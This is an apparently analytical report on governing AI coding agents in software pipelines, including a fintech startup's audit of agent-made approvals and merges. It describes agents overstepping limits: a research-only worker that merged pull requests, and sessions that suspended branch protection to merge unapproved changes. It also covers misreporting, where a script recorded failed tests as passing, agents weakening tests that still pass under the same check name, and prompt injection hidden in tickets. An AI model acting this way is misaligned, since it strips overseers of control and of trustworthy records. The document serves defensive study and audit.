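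Configuration files are a useful start because they list the tools an agent could use, but they do not show which ones it used. They can also mislead, because GitHub states that Copilot's cloud agent ignores the file exclusions administrators set and can read and change those files. Logs also have gaps. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's audit log records that a review was submitted but not whether the reviewer approved the change, so the approval has to be checked in the pull request.

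### Changes that pass separately and fail together

The retry ticket also shows how two good changes can together produce a bad result. In one session, an agent makes the client library retry up to three times when the gateway refuses an order. In another, the gateway is changed to retry up to three times when a server refuses an order. The library's tests use a stand-in gateway that refuses everything, and they confirm that the library stops after four attempts. The gateway's tests do the same with stand-in servers. Both suites pass, and each reviewer sees a small, sensible change.

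After both changes are live, the gateway makes four attempts for each of the library's four, so one refused order reaches the servers 16 times. In general, *m* layers that each allow *k* retries can produce (*k* + 1)<sup>*m*</sup> attempts, so a third layer would bring the total to 64. A faulty script sending 300 refused orders a minute would generate 4,800 requests a minute, the kind of overload the rate limiter was supposed to prevent.

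This failure occurs only when both changes are present, so no merge order prevents it. A test can detect it only by running both new revisions together and counting what arrives at the servers. The test evidence should include the commit hash from each repository, because a pass for one pair of revisions does not show that another pair would pass.

Other failures do depend on order. If a program starts using a new library function before the library's new version is available, it breaks. With three changed repositories, each in its old or new state, there are eight combinations. A fixed release order reduces these to four: nothing released, then one, two and three of the changes. mabl maintains a file of more than 850 lines that records the dependencies of 79 repositories and the order in which to release them. Agents consult it to decide which repositories need changes and which to merge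 first. Rolling back a single repository later can produce a combination that nobody tested.

Even with this file, mabl's agents lose track of dependencies once a feature spans more than about three repositories. An agent might correctly update repositories A, B and C but miss that D uses the same shared library. Because D has no pull request, its tests may never run against the new library, and every check that did run can pass. The healthcare platform's pass rate was similarly misleading because it ignored checks that returned no result. A script could use the dependency file to list the affected repositories and block the release if any of them, such as D, has no result.

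Copilot's one-repository limit makes each change easier to contain but leaves people to connect related changes. The retry ticket would need two runs, with two pull requests and two session logs. Teams can now view pull requests from different repositories in one Slack channel. This might have helped a reviewer notice the double retries, but it would not have tested the two changes together.

JavaScript developers have had the same trouble publishing related packages through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Maintainers using its staged publishing had to approve each package separately, so an installation could fail if only some of the packages had been published. On 30 November 2026, GitHub announced a single approval for an exact set of packages and versions, in a post reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026). A company could likewise approve a tested set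 of changes across repositories as one release.

### Instructions hidden in tickets

A language model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the two. Anyone who can write in a ticket may therefore be able to direct the agent that reads it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

GitHub lists hidden messages in issues and comments among the known risks of Copilot. An attacker can put text inside an HTML comment, which a browser does not display. A developer would see an ordinary bug report, while the agent would also receive an instruction to copy passwords into the code. GitHub therefore removes hidden characters and HTML comments before the agent receives the text, and a firewall restricts the agent's internet access in case an attack gets through.

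The filter cannot help with visible text that nobody reads, such as a line in the middle of a long error log. The check for write access has a similar gap, because it applies to the person who posts the text, who may not have written it. If a wholesaler employee with write access pastes a customer's email into an issue, the customer's text passes the check.

Jira may widen the gap. GitHub says its Jira integration passes a ticket's title, description, labels, comments and custom fields to Copilot. The person who starts the agent must have write access to the repository, but GitHub mentions no such check in its instructions for people who commented earlier. An administrator can also set up Jira to start Copilot when someone applies a label.

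Information can also leak in the other direction, without any attacker. GitHub warns that the context Copilot takes from Jira goes into the pull request, which everyone can see if the repository is public. A customer's complaint in a private ticket could thus become public because a developer assigned the ticket to Copilot. A review of the code alone could easily miss this leak.

No filter catches everything, so it is safer to limit what a misled agent can do. By default, Copilot automations ignore events from people without write access. An automation's creator can change that default and selects which tools the automation may use. An agent that only sorts incoming tickets doesn't need permission to push code, and without that permission, an injected instruction to change the software would fail.

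*Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes a stricter separation for code from outside a project, in which accepting the idea and accepting the code are separate decisions. An agent condenses the outsider's code, tests and session transcript into a package of claims and evidence, which a person confirms. The project's own agent then writes new code from that package inside the project's environment.

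The wholesaler could adapt this by having a person approve a short plan, then giving the coding agent that plan without the original email. A hidden instruction would then reach the agent only if it got into the plan and the person missed it. mabl's interactive mode has a similar pause, but its headless mode can go from ticket to code with no person in between. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that their process is probably too heavy for small fixes. They piloted it on seven already merged public pull requests, so they haven't tested whether it saves reviewers work.

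### Agents that edit the pipeline

A hidden instruction does the most damage if it reaches the control plane, meaning the pipeline's configuration and approval rules. On GitHub, this configuration is stored in workflow files in the repository's ".github/workflows" folder.

An agent can weaken a check by editing these files, even without bad intentions. If asked to fix a slow or failing test run, it might edit the workflow so that the job called "tests" skips the difficult ones. The job then passes under the same name, which satisfies a branch rule that requires "tests" to pass. The pull request seems fine unless the reviewer reads the workflow file.

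Running a workflow is itself risky because workflows may have access to passwords and to tokens that can write to the repository. By default, GitHub runs no workflows on Copilot's pull requests until a person with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows", and it advises that person to look closely at any change in the workflows folder. This action approval comes before the full review of the code. Checking only that folder is not enough, because the workflow also runs the tests the agent wrote, and a test can misuse any credentials the workflow exposes.

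Under this default, nobody learns whether the agent's tests pass until a person approves the workflow run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting in March that removes the wait. GitHub warns in its instructions that the setting may let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. A team that wants faster results should first remove secrets and write permissions from the workflows that run on agents' branches.

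mabl's approval rules raise a related concern. The company manages them with Terraform, a tool that applies settings from text files, so the requirement for one human approval is itself a line of text that someone can edit. By February 2026, 60% of commits in mabl's infrastructure repositories were AI-assisted. The article does not say whether agents may edit the file that holds the approval rules. A prudent company would keep such files where agents have no write access. mabl does tell its repair agent to leave build-configuration errors alone, but that is an instruction and would need a matching permission to be dependable.

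Barnes and colleagues use the term "bounded autonomy" for the systems they examined, in which agents choose their own steps within a restricted range of actions and people decide what to merge. Copilot and mabl both fit that description. They argue that the safety of such systems comes mainly from the controls around the agent, and they found none with built-in safety constraints that would hold without those controls. Two companies can therefore run the same Copilot agent at very different levels of risk, depending on whether an administrator has exempted it from a branch rule or let its workflows run without approval. The evidence for a change has to include those settings as they were on the day of the change.

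Barnes and colleagues also found that companies were adopting these agents faster than researchers were learning to evaluate them. They suggest reporting how often people override an agent, how often its fixes cause new failures, and how often it breaks the limits on its actions, especially the limits that protect the control plane. mabl's article gives monthly counts of pull requests and releases but none of these measures.

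## Who approved the change: twelve weeks of records at a fintech startup

Bashi AI, the London startup whose production branch deploys automatically, has published figures on broken limits, which mabl's article lacks. Manji, the company's technical lead, examined all 786 pull requests merged into its product repository between 21 July and 16 October 2026 and matched them to saved transcripts of agent sessions. In the last two weeks of that period, there were 263 merges into main, excluding those by an automated dependency updater. All 263 had a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's, but for 71 of them the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account.

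Bashi AI's product reads borrowers' confidential financial documents for credit funds and drafts a memo that analysts use to decide whether to lend. Prospective clients asked how the company protects those documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. For the audit, the company had to be able to explain how any change had reached the product.

### Three people and one lead account

The engineering team is Manji and two software engineers, who review pull requests and write code with agents. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel and gave them different jobs. An orchestrator session kept track of the work, wrote instructions for other sessions and ran the merges. A project-management session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. "Lane" sessions each handled one feature or data task, and any session could start a short-lived worker for a single step.

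None of these agents had its own GitHub identity, unlike GitHub's Copilot agent. Manji's sessions all used Manji's login, the lead account, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the branch protection settings. The engineers' sessions used the engineers' logins.

The gate on main and production required each pull request to have one approval from an account other than its author's and a passing run of a check named "test". Agents ran one script to approve pull requests and another to merge them. The approval script read the checks on the pull request's latest revision and submitted an approval only if all of them had passed. The merge script took a list of approved pull requests and handled them one at a time. It brought each branch up to date with main, waited for the required check, and merged only if nobody had pushed another commit in the meantime.

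On 7 October the team split "test" into parallel jobs, with a final job that kept the old name and started only when the others had finished. A day later, the team added a test of row-level security, the database rules that limit which records each user can see. The new test runs only after a merge, so a pass on "test" doesn't show that one client's documents are hidden from another client.

### Matching GitHub's records to the transcripts

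To find which approvals and merges agents had carried out, Manji searched about 2,240 session files for the relevant commands and matched each command to the GitHub event that followed. The event had to come within ten minutes, or within four hours for scripts that wait for checks. A hand check of 30 matches confirmed 29. In the one error, a merge was matched to an agent command that had been stopped, but a later agent command had performed it.

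Of the 786 pull requests, 229 carried an explicit sign of agent work, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. Another 428 had no such marker but came from the lead account. Together, these 657 pull requests (84%) are counted as associated with agents. Including the unmarked ones seems reasonable, because agent sessions had opened 330 of the 342 that were recent enough to check. Of the rest, the dependency updater opened 63, and 66 came from the engineers' accounts without a marker, though agents may have helped write some of those too.

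The transcripts go back only to 14 September, because Claude Code deletes older ones. They come only from Manji's machine, so nobody could check whether agents had also submitted the engineers' approvals. Manji also directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and used Claude to help analyse the data and write the paper. Client confidentiality prevents the release of the transcripts, so outsiders cannot repeat the matching.

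The results about the gate are more reliable because they come from GitHub's own records. Many of the findings also reflect badly on the company and its technical lead, so selective reporting is less of a worry than it would be for a success story. The exact proportions come from one repository and three people, and other teams should not expect to reproduce them. The underlying problem can arise wherever agents use people's logins.

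### A rule for checking one merge

Manji's Algorithm 1 tests whether a merge had the evidence that the gate was meant to guarantee. Call the pull request's last revision *h* and the time of the merge *m*. The merge passes if it meets both conditions:

1. An account other than the author's approved *h* before *m*. The approval must be that reviewer's latest review before the merge, and it must not have been dismissed.
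2. Of the required check's runs on *h* that started before *m*, the most recently started one succeeded and finished before *m*.

Suppose the wholesaler repairs its rate limiter. Working through a developer's account, an agent moves the token buckets from each server's memory into a store that all four servers share. The pull request has this history:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | The agent opens the pull request with revision A, and the check starts |
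| 10:09 | The check passes on A |
| 10:20 | A colleague approves A |
| 10:31 | The agent pushes revision B, and the check starts again |
| 10:38 | The check passes on B |
| 10:41 | The colleague approves B |
| 10:42 | The developer reruns the check on B |
| 10:48 | The rerun passes |

A merge of B at 10:36 would fail both conditions, because the approval is for A and the check on B is still running. A merge at 10:40 would fail the approval condition, because the check has passed but the approval is still for A. A merge at 10:45 would fail the check condition, because the approval is valid but the latest run of the check is unfinished. A merge at 10:50 would pass both. The algorithm compares times and revisions because, the next day, the pull request would show an approval and a passing check in all four cases.

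If branch protection is set up like Bashi AI's and nobody has suspended it, GitHub should block the three bad merges. The algorithm is useful because it does not assume that protection was on. It is also slightly stricter, because it accepts only required checks that succeeded. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check may also count as satisfied if it was skipped or ended with a neutral result. Checking all 786 pull requests took roughly a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could run the calculation every night.

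The algorithm does not require the branch to be up to date with main, so a change can pass its check and still clash with something a colleague merged an hour earlier. Bashi AI's merge script reduced this risk by updating each branch first.

Leaving out the dependency updater, the results were:

| Period and destination | Merges | Passed both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
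| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into main | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

During the setup period, the required tests had passed before 379 of the 391 merges. However, 264 merges had no prior approval from a second account, and another 22 had approval only for an earlier revision. Administrators could merge anyway because GitHub exempts them from branch protection, including required reviews, unless a team chooses otherwise.

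### What the 71 approvals establish

Of the 263 merges into main during the enforced period, 192 relied on an approval from an engineer's account. Manji's sessions had opened 185 of those pull requests. The other 71 were pull requests from the engineers' accounts that only the lead account had validly approved, and an agent session had submitted every one of those approvals. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried an agent marker, so one agent had worked on the change and another had submitted the approval, although GitHub's record looks like one person checking another's work.

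Manji had intended the process to work this way. From 28 September, the lead account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and sessions submitted the approval for all of them. Sessions also issued nearly all of that account's merges.

Any number of the 71 changes, from none to all, may have gone in without a personal decision by Manji, the technical lead. Manji sometimes made the decision and had a session pass it on, and at other times left the decision to a session that had been told to look for faults. The transcripts contain the session's review and its command, but they cannot show whether Manji read the change. Manji kept no record of which approvals were which, so nobody can now narrow the range.

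The other 192 merges have not been verified as human-approved either. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, and that the engineer then checks the findings and decides whether to post them. This describes a human decision, but the evidence is the engineer's own account to a manager, which doesn't specify how much of the code a person read.

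Public data had already shown a difference between the account that acts and the person who decides. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, studied 29,585 pull requests involving five AI coding tools, mostly from the middle of 2025. Automation accounts made only 54 of the merges. In 33 of these, a person had reviewed the change first, so the bot may only have carried out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, and it was impossible to tell from the logs whether they came from a merge rule set up by a person or from an agent's decision.

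Chung and Hassan treat those 21 as an upper limit on merges that agents authorised by themselves. They classed an account as an agent if GitHub labelled it a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude". An agent using a colleague's ordinary login would have counted as human, as would the Bashi AI sessions that merged through Manji's account. The true number could therefore be higher, and the finding that people hold almost all merge authority depends partly on account names.

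The missing information would determine whether a change met a stricter standard than SOC 2, such as SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public framework for protecting software from tampering. At the highest level of SLSA's *Source* requirements, two "trusted persons", both human, must agree to every change before it enters a protected branch. An approval that Manji decided on might qualify, but one that a session decided on would not. A company can exempt a "trusted robot", but only if no single person can influence its identity or code. A session that takes its instructions from the technical lead and works through the lead's login would hardly meet that condition.

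### Suspended enforcement and late approvals

Eighteen of the 59 merges in the transition period failed the algorithm's check. Seventeen of them, 16 into main and one into production, violated the company's control. The other went into a working branch, which the control did not cover.

All 17 happened because agents had suspended enforcement. On 29 September, a script lifted the approval requirement for about ten seconds to merge one pull request. The next day, the team recorded an emergency change while fixing a security problem. Scripts then repeatedly exempted administrators from the rule, merged a pull request and immediately restored the rule. The lead account could do this because it had permission to change the protection settings as well as to approve and merge.

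Thirteen of the 17 merges received an approval afterwards and four never did. A late approval can show that someone accepts the change, but it can't prevent the merge. At Bashi AI it may not show even that, because sessions submitted every approval from the lead account during this period, including any late ones.

The emergency process in AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) still includes authorisation, testing and approval. Kiel (2024), giving an auditor's view in *Emergency Changes*, says a company should define an emergency in advance so that nobody can use the label to skip the normal rules. A designated person should still approve the change, preferably someone other than whoever makes it, and the company should document the reasons and review the result.

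By those standards, the 16 merges made under the recorded emergency are partly defensible. The merge on 29 September is less so, because it came a day before the emergency was recorded. The four changes that nobody approved are the hardest to defend, since an emergency can explain late approval but not the lack of any approval in the next two weeks.

The number of violations also depends on the start date chosen for the control. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session removed that restriction, and that session and its workers merged nine unapproved pull requests before restoring it. Manji counts these merges as part of the setup period because the team began working under the rule the following Monday. If the count started when the rule first applied to administrators, the total would rise from 17 to 26.

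An outsider could easily miss all of this because GitHub's settings page shows only the current rules. An auditor who opened it on 16 October would have found enforcement fully on. Bashi AI's plan did not include API access to GitHub's audit log. Manji reconstructed the history from transcripts and from a change log that agents had helped to write. Any change a person made by hand on the website would be missing from the transcripts.

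Under SLSA's continuity rule, if a revision enters main while a control is off, the company can claim that control only from a later revision onwards. Bashi AI therefore could not claim unbroken enforcement from 28 September, even though the control was in force for most of the week. It would have to restart the period of continuous enforcement after the last suspension.

### Four failed checks recorded as passing

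On 1 October, the merge script recorded four merges as having passed their tests when they had not. Someone had rerun a failed job, and the script then read the pull request's combined status instead of the result of "test" on the latest revision. Three had a failed run before the merge, and no run had started for the fourth. All four also lacked prior approval, so the 18 failures already include them.

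The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day, so the changes may have been sound. The mistake still mattered because branch protection was off and the script was the only check left. With branch protection on, GitHub would have blocked the merges regardless of the script's result. The change log then repeated the script's error, which is a good reason not to accept an agent's account of its own work as independent evidence.

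The team corrected the script so that it requires the named check to have passed on the latest revision. It also restored branch protection as a second barrier that does not depend on the script.

### Seven merges in 58 seconds

The remaining failures came from a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each builds on the branch of the one below. Developers use stacks to split a large change into pieces that are easier to review. Only the bottom pull request is set to merge into main.

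Bashi AI's sessions had built a redesign of the product's front end as a stack of eight changes. On 14 October, one engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, with a written review for each. The orchestrator planned to merge the upper seven into the bottom one, then merge the combined change after a final review. It merged the seven from the top down in 58 seconds.

The top pull request had not changed since its approval, and its check had already run, so its merge passed the algorithm. But that merge added a commit to the branch below. The approval on the next pull request therefore applied to an old revision, and the required check had not run on the new one. The orchestrator merged that pull request anyway, which changed the one beneath it, and the same thing happened down the rest of the stack. As a result, six of the seven merges failed both conditions. Their checks started about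 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed.

The seven went into working branches, so none of them broke the company's control, which covered only main and production. The combined change then came to 1,325 lines in 56 files. When it reached the gate, GitHub dismissed the engineer's earlier approval because the revision had changed. The engineer approved the new revision at 17:51, the check passed at 18:06, and the merge into main followed 14 seconds later.

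Checking only the combined result is a reasonable way to handle a stack. SLSA ties each approval to a particular branch, so even a fully reviewed piece needs another review when it moves into a protected branch. Bashi AI had that second review, but it is unclear whether the engineer read the whole change again or relied on the eight reviews written less than an hour before. GitHub also lists the seven quick merges under Manji's name, although an agent planned and carried them out.

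On the protected branches, new revisions often cancelled approvals. From 28 September onwards, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 pull requests, and all but one of the 84 were approved again before merging. In 29 of the 106 cases, the new revision only brought the branch up to date with main. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort". Tying approvals to exact revisions prevents an old approval from covering new code, but it also produces some approvals that are formalities.

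### Instructions that agents could ignore

Bashi AI's written instructions proved much weaker than its branch protection. On 19 August, a worker that had been told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team learned of this from a routine query, not from the worker's report. Branch protection would now stop such a worker from merging an unapproved change into main, but not an approved one, even if its instructions forbade all merging.

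The team turned corrections like this into standing rules, kept in files for later sessions to read. Manji classified the 45 rules written between 21 September and 8 October by what enforced them. A technical mechanism fully backed three and partly backed seven. The other 35 were only instructions, so they could work only if a session received the file and followed it. A model helped with the classification and no second person repeated it, but even if a few rules were misclassified, most would still have no technical backing.

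Human reviewers' instructions could also get lost. On 16 October, shortly after the study's cutoff, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that a faulty figure, which the product would otherwise accept as valid, be fixed. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged through the lead account with the condition unmet. The engineer should have requested changes, since the gate doesn't check the text of an approval. However, GitHub lets anyone with write access dismiss a request for changes if the reviewer is unavailable, unless the team restricts that power.

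### The auditor's questions

Manji sets out the questions that an auditor might ask about a change, along with the limits of GitHub's answers:

| Auditor's question | What GitHub records | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | Account, result and time of each review | Whether a person or an agent decided |
| Was the approved version the one merged? | Revision named in the approval and the last revision | How closely anyone reviewed a change combined from a stack |
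| Did the required tests pass first? | Revision, times and result of each run | What the required check contained at the time |
| Did anything bypass the process? | Current protection settings | Past settings, and merges into unprotected branches |
| Who merged it? | Account and time | Whether an agent carried out the merge, and on whose instruction |

An auditor would probably start from the changes that reached customers, and Manji expects the audit to cover the five production releases and the changes in them. By the cutoff, those releases included 43 of the 71 merges that relied on agent-submitted approvals. Without further explanation, an auditor would read all 43 as approvals by the technical lead. The sample would not include the six stack merges that failed the algorithm.

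Manji proposes to disclose the practice in the system description, the company's own account of its service and controls in a SOC 2 report. Each such approval would also need a record that a person with authority took responsibility for the decision, and no such record exists for past approvals. No auditor has assessed the evidence, so it is unclear whether disclosure would be enough. KPMG expects forthcoming revisions of the criteria to cover AI, so the rules may also change.

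The lead account at Bashi AI could approve a change, merge it and switch off the rule requiring approval. Auditors call this management override, meaning that a senior person can bypass the controls that apply to everyone else. This weakness would concern an auditor even if the company used no agents, but the agents made bypassing the controls quick and routine.

### Proposed remedies

Manji ends with a checklist of eight measures. Only one was in place during the study, the requirement that merge tools read the named check rather than a combined status. Manji has run the algorithm once and recommends running it on a schedule, with separate results for each destination branch. Bashi AI has not yet tested the other proposals.

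The most important recommendation is to give each agent role its own identity and reserve approval for people. Separate identities alone would not prevent agents from approving changes, because on GitHub the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. Manji's solution uses a code-owners file, which assigns parts of the repository to named reviewers, and branch protection, which can require their approval. If the file lists only people, agents can still comment and review, but their approvals cannot satisfy the rule.

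GitHub applies the code-owner review requirement only to code that has an owner, so a folder missing from the code-owners file would not be covered. The file should therefore list owners for the whole repository, including the file itself. Unless the team names one app as the only accepted source of a status check, anyone with write access can also set that check's result. An agent with its own account and write access could then report its own tests as passing.

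Reserving approval for people looks manageable at Bashi AI's scale. The lead account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests in 15 working days, or about six a day. The engineers' accounts already gave a median of 6.5 approvals on each day they reviewed. The figures do not show how long a careful decision takes, and a company with many more agents might want a less strict rule. Administrators who let Copilot approve pull requests on GitHub can limit those approvals to chosen file paths. A team could then accept an agent's approval for documentation but require a person's for payments.

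Another proposal is to require approval of the latest version from someone other than the last person to push a commit. This might have blocked some of the 71 merges, because the lead account had sometimes updated the branch before approving the change. Whether it would have done so depends on whether GitHub counts such an update as a push that needs review, which Manji has not tested.

Manji would also put a session identifier in every review and merge message. That would make it easier to find the right transcript, but an agent could write a false identifier, just as it could falsify any other decision record it can write. Better evidence would come through a channel no agent can use, such as an approval from an account that only a person can operate.

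The team's remaining proposals are to log every change to branch protection, including who made it and why, and to record what the required check contained in each period. It would also decide which branches need evidence and periodically ask reviewers what they read. It has already prepared its tests for GitHub's merge queue, which checks each change together with the latest main and any changes ahead of it in the queue.

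Three days after the cutoff, Bashi AI had not turned on the queue. Its agents were still using the lead account, and the branches used for stacks were still unprotected. Before an auditor tests the controls, Manji plans to introduce separate identities, session identifiers and the rule on the latest push, and to decide which branches the gate covers.

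## What people check when they approve agent work

Bashi AI's records could not show how closely anyone had read a change, and the engineers described their reviewing to their own technical lead. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, anonymous survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The survey distinguished reviewing the code an agent writes from approving the actions it asks to take while working, such as running a command or reading a file. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

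### Who answered the survey

The researchers recruited developers over five weeks in August and September 2026. Social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, brought in 492 submissions. Another 91 came from Prolific, a paid survey platform the researchers used to reach developers outside North America. Respondents could earn six dollars for a valid response, enough to attract people and bots with no interest in the subject.

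The first round of screening removed 122 submissions, mostly because they were incomplete, were duplicates or failed an attention check. Five came from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. The researchers then dropped 251 responses that took less than 13 minutes. A manual review removed seven more, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

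The researchers kept only about a third of the submissions and excluded most of the others because of the time limit. They chose the limit after seeing that completion times fell into two groups, so the choice could have affected the results. However, the limit excluded nobody from Prolific, and the main estimates had the same direction in both groups.

The sample does not represent developers in general. About 64% lived in the United States, 79% used Claude Code and half used agents every day. More than a third worked on production systems.

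### Careful readers who approve quickly

Across the seven types of action in the survey, the share of developers who often approved requests without close review ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for access to the internet and outside tools. The 61% figure is higher because it counts everyone who often did so for at least one type. Some of those approvals were probably sensible, since a familiar, low-risk command needs little review.

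Among developers who reviewed code less carefully, the share was 67%. The difference could be due to chance. The odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.42, so developers who review code carefully might be much more careful when approving requests, or slightly less careful. A company cannot assume that a developer who reads every line of code also looks closely at every request.

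Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve, without careful checking, four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more requests. Another possible explanation is that experienced users watch the agent and interrupt it when something looks wrong. This fits Anthropic's records of Claude Code sessions, which Wu and colleagues cite, where experienced users turned on automatic approval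 more often but also interrupted more often.

How much freedom an agent received depended much more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in reported autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained about 2%. Developers who gave agents more freedom did not report using more safeguards to compensate. If a company leaves permissions to each developer, the same agent doing the same job may therefore have very different limits depending on who is using it.

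### A deletion that leaves no trace in the code

Suppose a developer at the wholesaler asks an agent to repair the rate limiter. The agent needs clean data for its tests, so it asks to run an existing script that empties the orders table and loads 50 sample orders. The script acts on whichever database the developer's terminal is connected to. That morning, the developer connected the terminal to the live database to investigate a complaint and left it connected. The developer clicks "allow", and the script deletes the day's real orders.

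The pull request contains 40 correct lines of rate-limiter code, and the tests pass. A colleague could study those lines for an hour without learning about the deletion, because the script was already in the repository and the agent did not change it.

The original four-server flaw is the reverse case. The agent only read files, edited code and ran tests, all harmless actions that someone watching each request would have had no reason to refuse. The mistake was in the code, where a reviewer who knew about the four servers could have found it.

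The two checks also happen under different conditions. A code reviewer examines existing code, can take a day over it and can ask a colleague. A developer approving an action has to predict its effects, often in the middle of other work, and those effects may depend on facts the request does not show. For example, the script's name would have been the same if the terminal had been connected to the test database.

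Wu and colleagues propose that agents show which files or resources an action will touch before asking for permission. A request that read "delete 4,212 orders from the live database" would be much harder to approve by accident. They hypothesize that such previews improve decisions but leave testing this to later studies. Giving the session a credential that cannot delete live orders is more dependable, because a careless approval then cannot delete them.

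If an agent deletes data, the company needs a record of the command, the database and the credential it used. Only 41 of the 203 developers (20%) reported logging or auditing agent actions, while 63% said they required approvals or warnings before risky ones. Many teams may require approvals or warnings without keeping a record that anyone later examines.

### What reviewers want to see

When reviewing agents' code, 63% of the developers compared it with the requirements and 56% inspected the diff. Fewer relied on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%). The 21% is strikingly low given that separation of duties depends on a second person, but many respondents were freelancers, who may have no colleague to ask.

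About 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' output, and 55% had difficulty reviewing changes that were large or spread over several files. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, such as getting the work right and checking it. 35% mentioned more transparency about what the agent was doing and why, 34% mentioned firm limits on its access, and 19% mentioned being able to undo its mistakes. One developer asked for "a persistent, reviewable action log". Another wanted the agent to test its work and explain what it had changed before asking for approval.

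These answers depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked developers for the one thing they would fix or add, far fewer mentioned limits or transparency. Developers may require both before handing over more authority but care less about them in everyday use.

The survey also asked when agents should stop and check in. Respondents most often chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%), and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. Stopping for ambiguous instructions would have helped the wholesaler, whose ticket gave no number for the limit. If the agent had asked, there would have been a record of a person choosing 20 orders.

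### What public repositories record

Surveys depend on people remembering and admitting what they do. Repository records avoid that problem but leave out most of what happens before a pull request. Chung and Hassan found 21 bot merges with no recorded review among 29,585 pull requests. They also found that work done with GitHub Copilot entered a review stage 90.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for Devin and 51.3% for Cursor. With OpenAI's tools, 76.5% of pull requests went straight from development to a merge, with no recorded review.

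The review stage in this study begins when somebody submits or requests a review, so the 90.3% may include pull requests that nobody examined. Time spent in review is also hard to interpret. The median for Copilot was three hours, but a pull request may wait for three hours and then get a minute's attention. Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second "Looks Good To Me" and a thorough reading look identical in their data.

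GitHub may show no review for code that somebody has read in full, because a developer can read and fix an agent's code in an editor and then merge it without asking a colleague. In projects that used both kinds of tool, the differences in reviewing partly reversed, so the projects' own rules probably explain some of the differences.

The sample came from public repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and about 92% of the pull requests dated from April to September 2025. It left out 42% of Copilot's pull requests, mostly because the downloaded history stopped before they were merged or closed. Those were often the busiest and may have had the most discussion.

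Action approvals do not appear in these records. The survey covers them, but it cannot show whether a quick approval was a mistake or how often one caused harm. A company could measure this more directly by borrowing from mutation testing. It could occasionally have an agent ask permission for a harmless action that looks dangerous, such as deleting a dummy customer database, and count how many developers refuse.

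### Agents as approvers

If people often approve work they have barely read, a company might prefer to have an agent read all of it and give the approval. GitHub has offered this option since September 2026. Each Copilot review now ends with an assessment of whether the change is ready to merge (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*). The assessment is only advice unless an administrator lets it count as an approval, and a new commit cancels that approval.

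A few days earlier, GitHub had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests opened by its own coding agent. This lets one Copilot agent write a change and another approve it, if the administrator allows it. The two agents have different roles but may share blind spots, as the Claude models on the healthcare platform might have.

Anthropic changed its position within the year. In March, when it launched a reviewing tool, it said that approving pull requests was "still a human call", according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. On 23 November, it introduced Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, fix them and approve those that a team's policy allows. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that a change can merge without a person touching it if the team's policy permits this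 and GitHub's auto-merge is turned on.

The team writes that policy in a repository file, as Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes. This makes the file part of the control plane, so any change to it should need a person's approval.

### More than 30,000 merges a day

The volume of code changes at Anthropic helps explain its interest in agent approval. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, published on 13 October 2026, describes how the company replaced Git, the usual version-control software, in its main shared repository. According to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*, a Japanese summary of the post, merges there rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. The seven engineers who built the replacement now review the intent of each change instead of reading it line by line.

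At 30,000 changes a day, one merges about every three seconds. If the tests take ten minutes, a queue that tested one change at a time would handle only 144 a day. To keep up, it would have to test about 208 at once, each on the assumption that those ahead of it will pass. If 1% of changes fail, there is only about a 12% chance that all the changes ahead of the last one pass, so the queue would constantly have to rerun tests.

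Therefore, Anthropic now relies mainly on automated tests that run after code is merged and before it is deployed, and Claude repairs the resulting conflicts. Some testing may still happen before the merge. If the later tests work, customers are as well protected as before, but other developers and agents may build on faulty code before the tests catch it.

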